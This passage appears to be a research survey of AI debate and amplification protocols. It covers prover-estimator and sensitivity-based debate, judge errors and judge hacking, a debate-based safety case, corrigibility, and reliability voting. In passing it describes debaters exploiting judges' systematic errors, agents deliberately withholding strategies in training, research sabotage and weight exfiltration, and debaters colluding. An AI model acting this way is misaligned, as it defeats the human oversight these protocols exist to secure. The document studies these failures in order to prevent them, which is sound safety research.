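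Expanding only the disputed part of an argument saves work, but Bob has to know which step to dispute. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each of them takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps and justifies only the one Bob picks, the debate needs just 2,000. But if her steps include claims that neither debater can settle, such as whether a huge number has a factor in a given range, Bob still has to guess which step to pick.

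The researchers considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions at all. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy says there is no factor in a range where Bob knows there is one, he has exposed a bluff. But one reader objected that the copy could say it didn't know. For some problems, including certain puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, Bob also has no practical way to write a realistic question whose answer he already knows. The researchers could not say in general when the test would work.

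### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the error. He only has to say how likely each claim is. The protocol dates from 2025, and the 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main proof. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns more if her answer agrees with his estimate.
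2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the original question. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice named, she gains. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
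5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat the process from step 2. At the lowest level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice again says that RSA-2048 is prime, and Bob puts the probability at zero. She chooses X so that the factor is equally likely to be above or below it, then claims that there is no factor below X and none above. Bob replies that each claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that exactly one of them is. His estimates are consistent, since they leave no chance that both claims are true. Alice could gain only if she knew which of Bob's 50 per cent estimates was too high, and she knows no more about that than he does.

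An honest Alice can struggle to defend a correct answer, however. Suppose her answer is correct but rests on 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest Bob says that her answer has no chance of being correct, gives each sub-claim a 99 per cent chance of being true, and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent too, and the estimate for each sub-claim is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice gains very little whichever sub-claim she picks. If she had made an obfuscated argument with 100 sub-claims and one hidden error, an honest Bob would have given the same estimates.

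To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that is less sensitive to errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In the example with 100 necessary sub-claims, a 1 per cent chance of error in each can be enough to overturn the conclusion for certain, so ρ is 100. When ρ is low, the conclusion can survive some errors. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake in the earlier proof, which came from a definition that limited conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given others. The corrected definition limits the chance of error in each sub-claim taken alone.

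The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that catching Bob late makes up for anything he gained earlier. In a debate with d levels, if the decomposition is ρ-stable and Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. If she sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly this amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her reward.

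Only completeness depends on stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, a dishonest Alice still can't profit, but an honest one may not be able to win. The protocol is therefore safe to use on questions that may have no stable argument, though it rejects some correct answers.

The protocol has three other drawbacks:

- **The guarantee is an average.** It covers a whole distribution of questions, and Alice may still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one.
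- **Bob's work grows very fast with the number of sub-claims.** With q sub-claims at each level, the bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ. That is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten.
- **Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.** The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob finds a reply to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a Bob who has adapted to her. Their proof constructs a suitable Bob by repeatedly finding and correcting errors that Alice could exploit. Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't show whether training would find him.

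### Barnes's doubts

When the protocol came out in 2025, Barnes praised its formal work but thought it should do little to change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title a little misleading. Her concern had always been completeness. She and Christiano had asked how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in their original post.

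She saw two remaining hopes. One is that the problem rarely comes up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are harder to construct than she had thought or because there is usually a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. The other is a protocol for determining whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. For example, mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge a proposed lemma about primality testing, but they have nothing similar for guessing where the factors of RSA-2048 lie.

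One of the researchers behind the announcement replied that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, but most people familiar with the problem had not, so the result should be significant news to them. The announcement had also acknowledged that the work did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and both sides wanted more experiments to find out.

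Barnes seems right about the problem as she and Christiano posed it. The protocol removes the reward for obfuscation, which is an advance on earlier recursive debates, but it does so by treating fragile honest arguments the same way as obfuscated ones. The 2026 version kept the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and Chen had earlier corrected the prover-estimator proof. In the new protocol, Bob no longer needs to estimate probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round.

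Their example is an AI system that has written a social-science paper. The paper relies on a statistical assumption, and the debaters have agreed to accept the assumption if most of the published papers in the field are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption in fact lacks a majority, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds that she counted as support. His chance of picking a false one is

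(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

He doesn't need to know which papers Alice has lied about, and the chance is the same whether there are 100 papers or 100,000.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. If she has lied about just one of them, the majority disappears, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking that paper. Under the new protocol he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that we should distrust any argument that relies on many imprecise human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong.

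The measure of sensitivity comes from an older branch of complexity theory and is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. For every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

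Bob then picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she lied about form one of these sets, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie.

If 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, at least 17 of the 66 must be false to overturn the majority. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If only 50 papers support it, each one needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. If a conclusion requires all q of its sub-claims to be true, the total is q. The new measure equals the ρ in prover-estimator debate, so both protocols accept the same arguments. The weights are easy to find for a majority vote because all the supporting papers play the same role, but for a less regular rule Bob may have to consider a very long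 list of sets.

If Alice lies about the original question, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a lie down each level. Over d levels, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, where a person judges it, is at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch her with 99 per cent probability. If each claim splits into q = 99 sub-claims, a full search would have to check

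qᵈ = 99⁵ = 9,509,900,499

claims at the bottom. The saving is large, but it is smaller in kind than the gains in the proofs for unlimited debaters. If d grows in step with log₂ n, where n is the length of the question, the full search grows roughly as n⁶·⁶ and the number of debates as n². Both are polynomial.

An honest Alice with a stable argument wins all of these debates, so a single loss shows that she has lied. This holds only if the judge never errs. If people misjudged one claim in 1,000, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least once in 4,700 debates.

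The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best way to play whatever the opponent does, so Bob can follow the same instructions against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but they report no experiments.

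None of this helps Bob factor RSA-2048. Alice's conclusion requires both halves of the range to be free of factors, so each split has a sensitivity of 2, and there are about 1,000 levels. Bob would need about 10³⁰⁸ debates, which is no better than guessing. If he set a limit on ρ below 2, he could reject the argument immediately, but he would also have to reject every honest argument that depends on two claims both being true, as mathematical proofs usually do. In their prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on a body of uncertain evidence.

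### Why a better protocol would need to know more about the judge

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol that gives the correct verdict with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and 90 per cent reliability, that is 820 answers. This minimum includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so he can't get around it by doing the checking himself.

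To see why, suppose that Alice's claim is true and that an honest Bob and the judge check 100 of the claims at the bottom of her argument. However they choose these claims, there is some set of answers that would make Alice's conclusion false if reversed, and they have at most a 100 in 1,024 chance of checking any answer in that set. If those answers were reversed, Bob and the judge would see exactly the same thing about 90 per cent of the time, even if they could read the whole argument and question Alice as much as they liked. The proof assumes that every claim at the bottom is a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

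The result applies to each argument separately, not just to the worst case, so we can't expect practical debates to avoid it. It also strengthens Barnes's point. If the only arguments for a true answer are long and sensitive, changing the rules of debate won't make them easy to verify while human judgment remains a black box.

This lower bound does not apply to the older single-model proofs, because they rewrite the judge as an equation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, since it would require something like reading the code behind that judgment. Partial knowledge of the judge might be enough to avoid the bound. *How to Avoid Debate* assumes for one of its main results that the judge's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, so the bound does not apply to that result. Its other main result requires a computation that still works when a small fraction of the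 judge's answers are wrong, which Li and colleagues identify as a special case of low sensitivity.

Another possibility is to make more use of Bob. In the new protocol he only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, although he can solve the same problems she can. Li and colleagues suggest that he might be able to exploit the limits on her computing power, but they don't know how.

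## What the proofs assume about judges, training and aims

The debates in these proofs end with a judge answering a small question. The proofs assume that the judge answers correctly, apart from random errors, and that the debaters already know how to play well. Either assumption could fail in practice even though the theorems are correct. The proofs also don't cover what a system does outside the debate.

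### When the judge hears too little

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey asked when the answer that wins a debate is also the accurate one. In their simplest model, feature debate, a list of features describes the world completely, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing N features each. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how common each kind of world is, updates them on what the debaters reveal, and then estimates the answer. A debater scores well if its answer is close to that estimate and its opponent's is far from it. Lying about a feature doesn't help a debater, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it.

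If the answer depends on no more than N features, honesty wins, because either debater can reveal them all without help. With one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if it passes six independent tests, each debater can make five statements, and only 1 bridge in 100 passes any given test. This bridge passes all six. Alice says it is safe and reports five passes, while Bob talks only about the colour of the paint, which is irrelevant to safety. The judge still thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of having passed the sixth test, and so a 1 per cent chance of being safe. Two debaters who play optimally would both answer 1 per cent from the start.

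The judge in the model treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it, whereas a shrewder judge would wonder why Bob never mentioned a failed test.

Other questions leave the judge undecided or swinging back and forth. If each of six tests is a coin toss and the answer depends on whether the number of passes is odd or even, the judge's estimate is still one half after seeing five results. If passes are rare, the judge never expects another one, so each new pass reverses a confident verdict. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. One such statement from Bob drives the judge's estimate to zero, and Alice needs at least one turn to bring it back.

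Kovařík and Carey suggest a way to spot some of these failures without knowing the right answer. If the debaters' scores change a lot when they swap speaking order, the debate is probably far from the truth. But this check would miss the bridge, where the estimate is 1 per cent whoever speaks last.

Debate does better when the pieces of evidence are independent, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. If we measure belief by the logarithm of the odds, the judge's final belief is a simple sum:

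final belief = starting belief + Alice's N strongest points − Bob's N strongest points.

Speaking order no longer matters, and the error depends only on the difference between what the two sides left unsaid. Debate also works well when most features have little effect on the answer. Suppose each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and feature i can account for at most 1/2ⁱ of the variation in the answer. After N rounds, the error is at most 1/2^√N of the full range of answers, with √N rounded down. For 25 rounds, this bound is about 3 per cent.

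The debates in the earlier proofs avoid the bridge problem with a rule that feature debate leaves out. Alice can claim that the bridge passed all six tests, and Bob then has to name one it failed. Kovařík and Carey thought high-level claims like this were critical to debate's success. With this rule the judge needs to hear very little, but the verdict depends entirely on whether the judge is right about the one test Bob names. Kovařík and Carey sketched how to model a judge with biased starting beliefs and left the analysis for later work.

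### Errors that a debater can steer towards

Suppose the judge in the debate about primes is right about 19 of the 20 numbers but thinks that 9 is prime. Alice again claims nine primes up to 20 instead of eight, and splits her total exactly as before. Her only false figures are the ones that count 9, and if Bob challenges those, he ends up at the question of whether 9 is prime, which the judge gets wrong. Her dishonest strategy therefore wins whatever Bob does. An honest Alice who says eight would lose, because Bob could lead her to the same question.

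More generally, honesty loses if the debater with the wrong answer can respond to every challenge with a line of argument that ends in either a true claim or a false one that the judge accepts. A judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether this can happen, because a single error is enough if the debater can always steer the debate to it.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this concern to debates that repeatedly split a question. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors, and some models trained on debate have already learned to do it. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that judges need to be reliable in the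 worst case, across all the claims an adversary could reach.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial defence. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most that fraction, and he may then change the judge's answer to any of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such changes.

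With ε at 5 per cent, Bob can change the answer for one of the 20 numbers. He changes 9 to "not prime", and the dishonest Alice loses. But an honest Alice who claims exactly eight primes loses too, since changing one answer changes the count. She could safely claim at least six, because the judge's error and Bob's change can remove at most two. Like the protocols that reject sensitive arguments, this one accepts only claims that still hold when a few answers change.

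Bob's set would be far too large to write down. UK AISI suggests asking a saved copy of Bob whether any given question is in the set, as in cross-examination. Sampling questions from μ then shows whether the copy objects too often. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and it is unclear what the protocol would guarantee for debaters with limited computing power.

Choosing μ is also hard. Developers could use the questions that people normally encounter, but trained debaters may steer towards a strange set of questions, most of which could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. In the debate about primes, only one number in 20 was a problem, but every debate could end on one of those numbers. Developers could instead use the questions that debates actually reach. They can record these, but they still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

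Readers of the post asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One respondent suggested getting more accurate answers from teams of experts with more time. The respondent also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little, but admitted that this would set ε by usefulness rather than safety. A reader also worried that for a narrow question Bob could overrule the answer to every relevant question, because those questions make up a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

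Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries as another defence. If three jurors each have a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a question, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. But if each has a 60 per cent chance, the majority is wrong about 65 per cent of the time, and with 101 jurors this rises to about 98 per cent. A dishonest debater will look for questions of the second kind, where adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. Diversity helps if it leaves fewer than half the jurors mistaken on every question the debater can reach.

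Voudouris and colleagues expected that a majority vote would not correct a bias that most jurors share, as Carro and colleagues note. They left open how diverse the jurors need to be, how much weight to give their confidence, whether they should confer, and whether to mix people with models. Early experiments on these questions have had mixed results.

### Learning from verdicts alone

Even if the judge never errs, the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this learning over a series of rounds, each with a new yes-or-no question. The Proposer gives an answer, the Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know the judge's rule for deciding, only a set of rules that contains it. Nobody tells them the correct answer. A mistake is any round in which the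 Proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the verdict.

Chen and colleagues (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2025) had already solved an easier problem. They modelled debate as a single game, with a fixed table of payoffs, that the debaters play repeatedly. They found efficient "no-regret" strategies, with which a debater does about as well on average in the long run as it would have done by always using the strategy that turned out best. If both debaters in a zero-sum game use such strategies, their average play approaches an equilibrium. But as Lechner and colleagues point out, these models assume that the equilibrium answer is correct, and the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides.

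The new model has difficulties that don't arise in a known game. Suppose the debaters face the same question in every round, and the Proposer can use either a sound argument or a weak one. The judge always reaches the correct answer if the Proposer uses the sound argument, but adopts the Responder's answer if it uses the weak one. The Proposer keeps using whatever wins and tries something else when it loses. If the Responder always contradicts it, the Proposer finds the right answer and the sound argument after at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If the Responder always agrees, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument will win every round and never learn. This has a 1 in 4 chance, so the average number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

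It may seem strange for a Responder to agree, but the usual objective doesn't rule it out. Earlier theory scores the Responder by how many rounds it loses. In the worst case the Proposer is always right and always has a sound argument, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does, and by this measure all its strategies are equally good. Lechner and colleagues instead use the Responder's regret, which leaves out rounds that no reply could have won. With a judge who never errs, the Proposer's regret is simply its number of losses, and

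mistakes ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret.

If both debaters keep their regret low, the Proposer makes few mistakes.

Lechner and colleagues show that opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can make T/2 mistakes over T rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one. In their example, the debaters know that the answer to every question but one is no. To defend "no", the Proposer has to choose the right one of two arguments, and the right choice varies unpredictably between questions, so a Responder that plays well can win half of these rounds. The debaters don't know the answer to the remaining question, and the judge always decides it correctly.

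The paper's introduction calls learning "impossible" for opposed debaters in such cases, but the example shows only that they can meet this objective without learning. A Proposer that expects to lose half the rounds in the worst case can guess at random whenever the special question comes up without worsening that worst case. If the question comes up every time, the Proposer will be wrong half the time forever. It could instead learn by remembering the judge's first verdict on the special question. It would then have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake on that question.

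For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic strategy can guarantee. They calculate d from a tree of possible courses of training, counting the mistakes the debaters would have made on each path under the least favourable rule that fits all the verdicts. The calculation has to keep track of past mistakes because the debaters never find out which of their answers were wrong. If d is infinite, no deterministic strategy can guarantee any fixed limit on mistakes.

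If the judge gives the wrong verdict in k rounds, then for some sets of rules every strategy makes on the order of kd mistakes. For any set of rules with a finite d, a randomised strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. Errors do much less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct answer after each round. Ignoring constant factors, k false answers there lead to about k + √(kL) + L mistakes, where L is a similar measure of how hard the problem is to learn. With 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, and d and L both equal to 20, ordinary learning leads to about 165 mistakes and debate to about 2,000. A judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time could therefore produce a debater who is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and further training might not help.

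These are worst-case results. A language model has already learned a lot about how people judge arguments, so it may have far fewer rules to choose between than the theory allows for.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating agents. But the cooperating debaters they study share the goal of making few mistakes, and developers can't reward that goal directly because they see only the verdicts. If developers rewarded both debaters for favourable verdicts, the debaters might collude. Kovařík and Carey had warned that without a zero-sum reward, each debater may keep quiet about the other's faults in exchange for the same treatment. The results for cooperation show what debaters could learn if they already wanted the right answer, but debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

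### From honest answers to a safe system

Holland and colleagues argue that the guarantee from a correct verdict applies only to the claim under dispute, and does not make the whole interaction safe. Developers who want to rely on debate therefore have to show more than that honest arguments win.

Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of UK AISI drafted a fuller argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and continues to train it during deployment. The case rests on four claims:

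1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the debate game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues call this a sketch because it depends on unsolved research problems. The theorems about honesty bear mainly on the second claim, and even there they require that the agent's true answers have stable arguments and that debaters can't exploit the judges' errors. UK AISI acknowledges that systematic human error is a weak point of the case. For example, people who judge safety research may be too ready to believe that a new method works, and an agent could learn to exploit this. Developers can't test how judges handle the questions a highly trained debater would steer them towards until they have trained such a debater. UK AISI lists problems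 with human judges among the topics that need more research.

A high score in training is not enough to establish the first claim, because an agent could deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking). According to *Can we trust the judge?*, Buhl and colleagues suggest guarding against this by keeping Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws in her answers that a human judge might miss. Like the advice for prover-estimator debate, this gives Alice a stronger opponent, but it can reveal only the flaws that Bob learns to find, and Bob could hold back too.

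The third claim goes beyond the proofs, which analyse the debate game and not what happens after deployment. An agent may encounter questions and opportunities that never came up in training, and might behave honestly until one of them is worth exploiting. Continued training could correct this if judges keep reviewing the agent's new work, but the judges' errors would also keep affecting what the agent learns.

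The case needs the fourth claim because the agent is only "mostly" honest. An agent that is honest 99.9 per cent of the time may be safe if serious harm would take hundreds of false results, but not if one would be enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that alignment research can tolerate many errors. Training pressure tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Even correct results can add up to an overconfident safety assessment if the people combining them treat related evidence as independent. Debate may not solve this problem, because the paper notes that existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

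Focusing on research sabotage also makes it unusually easy to argue from honesty to safety, because an honest agent would not report a false result. But an agent might be able to copy its own weights to an outside server without making a false statement. Debate could expose this only if someone thought to ask about it and the judge had access to the relevant records.

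## The argument that a team of aligned agents stays aligned

Unlike debaters, the copies in an amplified team have no opponents, so developers need another reason to trust the team's answers. Christiano offers an argument by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove that something holds for every whole number. They prove it for the first number, then prove that if it holds for any one number, it also holds for the next.

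### The steps of the induction

As before, H is the human expert, Xₙ is the model after n rounds of training, and Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ) is H working with several copies of Xₙ. The argument has four steps:

1. X₁ is aligned.
2. If Xₙ is aligned, the team Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ) is aligned.
3. If the team is aligned, the model Xₙ₊₁ that learns from it is aligned.
4. Therefore every model from X₁ onwards is aligned.

The induction starts at X₁ because X₀ answers at random and isn't trying to do anything. X₁ learns only to answer as H would alone, so H can check its work without help.

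Step 2 is the conceptual question about amplification, and its answer determines whether HCH, the idealised tree of people, is aligned. Step 3 is about training, because distillation may fail to pass the team's alignment on to the new agent.

In his 2018 interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described two groups of critics who thought amplification was hopeless. The first group objected to step 2. They thought getting twenty AIs to be smarter together than any one of them, and still aligned, "already subsumes the entire alignment problem", so anyone who could do it would not need the rest of the method. The second group objected to step 3, because they thought it impossibly hard to stop a trained model from behaving very badly in situations that training did not cover. Christiano saw no fundamental reason it had to be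 impossible, but agreed that it looked very hard.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of step 2 the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis, which holds that if the solutions to the parts of a task are aligned, the complete solution will be too. In the proposed method, a powerful model splits a task into parts, a weaker model that people have aligned solves and judges each part, and the powerful model combines the solutions.

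Their example is an AI agent booking a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has three harmless procedures, which ask one person for their preferred restaurants, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. If the agent uses them in that order, it makes one booking. But it could also book a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions and look for a common choice afterwards. If six guests each name three different places, it makes 18 bookings. A judge who saw only the separate procedures would approve all three in both cases. Mai and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent, but they present no tests of it.

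### Corrigibility

Alignment is usually a matter of degree, whereas a property in a mathematical induction either holds or doesn't, so it can pass through any number of steps unchanged. If each round kept 99.9 per cent of a model's alignment, only about 37 per cent would be left after 1,000 rounds. The induction therefore needs a property that can survive small errors.

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) proposes such a property. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of their resources. It also helps ensure that later AI systems do the same. Other researchers had often used the word for narrower behaviour, such as not resisting an off switch.

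A model that plans transit might slightly overestimate how much the city cares about speed. If it pursued its own aims, it would try to make its successors overvalue speed too, and each of them might add further errors. A corrigible model would not have detected this error, but it would act on the city's preference for a more accurate model. It would ask questions, report its uncertainty and try to give its successors the city's aims instead of its own. Christiano compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the middle after a small misstep, whereas people on a balance beam would fall off.

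He thought the same would apply to teams. A team's aims may shift as it grows, but the team will keep trying to correct the shift unless it is large enough to destroy the team's corrigibility. This was an important reason for his optimism about amplification. If he was right, we could also treat alignment in the induction as something a model either has or lacks, and count failures as separate events without tracking every slight change.

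The argument depends on why the agent is corrigible. Some agents might accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term aims and correction helps achieve them. If their aims differed even slightly, the overseer could become an obstacle. Christiano had in mind agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, including a preference that they switch off when told to. He argued that even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that the person doesn't want to be lied to.

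The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that we shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough to formalise and check, because a principle that seems to work in a weak AI might lead to extreme behaviour once a more intelligent one reconsiders it. Christiano replied that corrigibility would influence how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule it applies and might later reinterpret. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a trained model will be like inside, which neither could examine in 2017.

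Christiano described his argument as "not at all formal", and it supports step 2 better than step 3. He granted that if a model has to learn corrigibility, it can also fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations. A corrigible agent that designs its own successor can choose a corrigible one, but in amplification the successor is produced by training. The team may want a corrigible successor and score its behaviour for corrigibility, but still not get one.

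Corrigibility is also less direct in a team than in a single agent. Christiano later discusses it as cooperation with whoever the agent is talking to, which for most copies in a large tree is another copy. The copy that estimates tunnel upkeep helps the copy that asked about costs, and may never hear of the city. The city benefits only if all the copies in this chain together pass on what it wants.

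### Reliability amplification

A corrigible agent may still fail occasionally. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A team has more chances to fail this way. If each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of acting badly and any of them can spoil the result, the team fails about 10 per cent of the time.

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements of any real system. Suppose each question in a tree splits into ten sub-questions, and the tree has four levels below the top. The number of nodes is

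1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111.

Each node fails with probability p = 1/10,000, and any failure spoils the final answer. The tree then fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹¹¹¹¹ ≈ 67 per cent.

Now suppose three copies work on each node and the node returns the majority answer. If the copies fail independently, the node fails only when at least two of them do, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 100 million. The whole tree then fails about 0.03 per cent of the time.

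But copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever misleads one may mislead all of them. If a tenth of failures affect all three copies at once, each node still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a way that voting can't correct.

| Arrangement at each node | Chance that a node fails | Chance that the tree fails |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| Majority of three, independent failures | About 3 in 100 million | 0.03% |
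| Majority of three, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 100,000 | 10.5% |
| Majority of 101, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 100,000 | 10.5% |

Going from three copies to 101 makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining failures are shared. To bring the tree's failure rate down to 1 per cent, less than about 1 per cent of all failures could be shared. The failure rate therefore depends far more on how often real models make the same mistakes than on how many copies vote.

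The assumption that any failure spoils the answer is pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, since many would do little damage. It is more reasonable for a copy trying to sabotage the team, which would choose its answer to do as much damage as possible.

Engineers have long used voting to make computers more reliable. In 1962 Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed a system in which three identical modules feed a voting circuit, which outputs the majority answer. As long as the voting circuit works, the system fails only if at least two modules fail. Each module outputs either 0 or 1, so there is always a majority. Developers have used similar votes so that language models can complete very long chains of simple steps, where each step also has one right answer.

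Most questions people would ask an amplified team don't have one right answer, so Christiano proposed a different kind of vote. Three agents discuss the question, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that an agent is acting against its overseer. The chance that two or more are doing so is about 3ε², which is tiny when ε is small, and the chance that exactly one is doing so is about 3ε. If the group then chose among the three proposals at random, the bad one would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about ε. The vote helps only to the extent that the two aligned agents can recognise a bad proposal. If they let it win one time in 30, the failure rate falls to about ε/10.

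Christiano pointed out several ways in which this could go wrong:

- **Good answers may not agree.** Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random among all 100. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, the bad answer doesn't stand out, and voting can't bring the failure rate below 1 per cent.
- **A plan may depend on the agent that made it.** If three agents propose different transit plans and the group takes the first step of one, it then relies on the agent that knows what comes next. To avoid this, the agents would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.
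- **The bad agent may be the cleverest.** It could steer the others towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they can't see. Three agents are also about three times as likely as one to include a bad agent, so the vote could make failure more common.
- **Discussion takes time.** An agent that spends half its time criticising other proposals has only half left for its own.

The last problem means that voting may reduce capability, while each round of amplification reduces reliability. Whether the two together make progress depends on the numbers. Consider a team of eleven, made up of one coordinator and ten assistants, which fails if any member does. Its failure rate is about 11ε. If three such teams vote and always recognise a bad proposal when only one team has gone wrong, the rate becomes about

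3 × (11ε)² = 363ε².

This is an improvement only if ε is below 1/363, or about 0.28 per cent. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 4 in a million after one round and keeps falling. A failure rate of 1 per cent rises to 3 per cent after one round, 20 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three.

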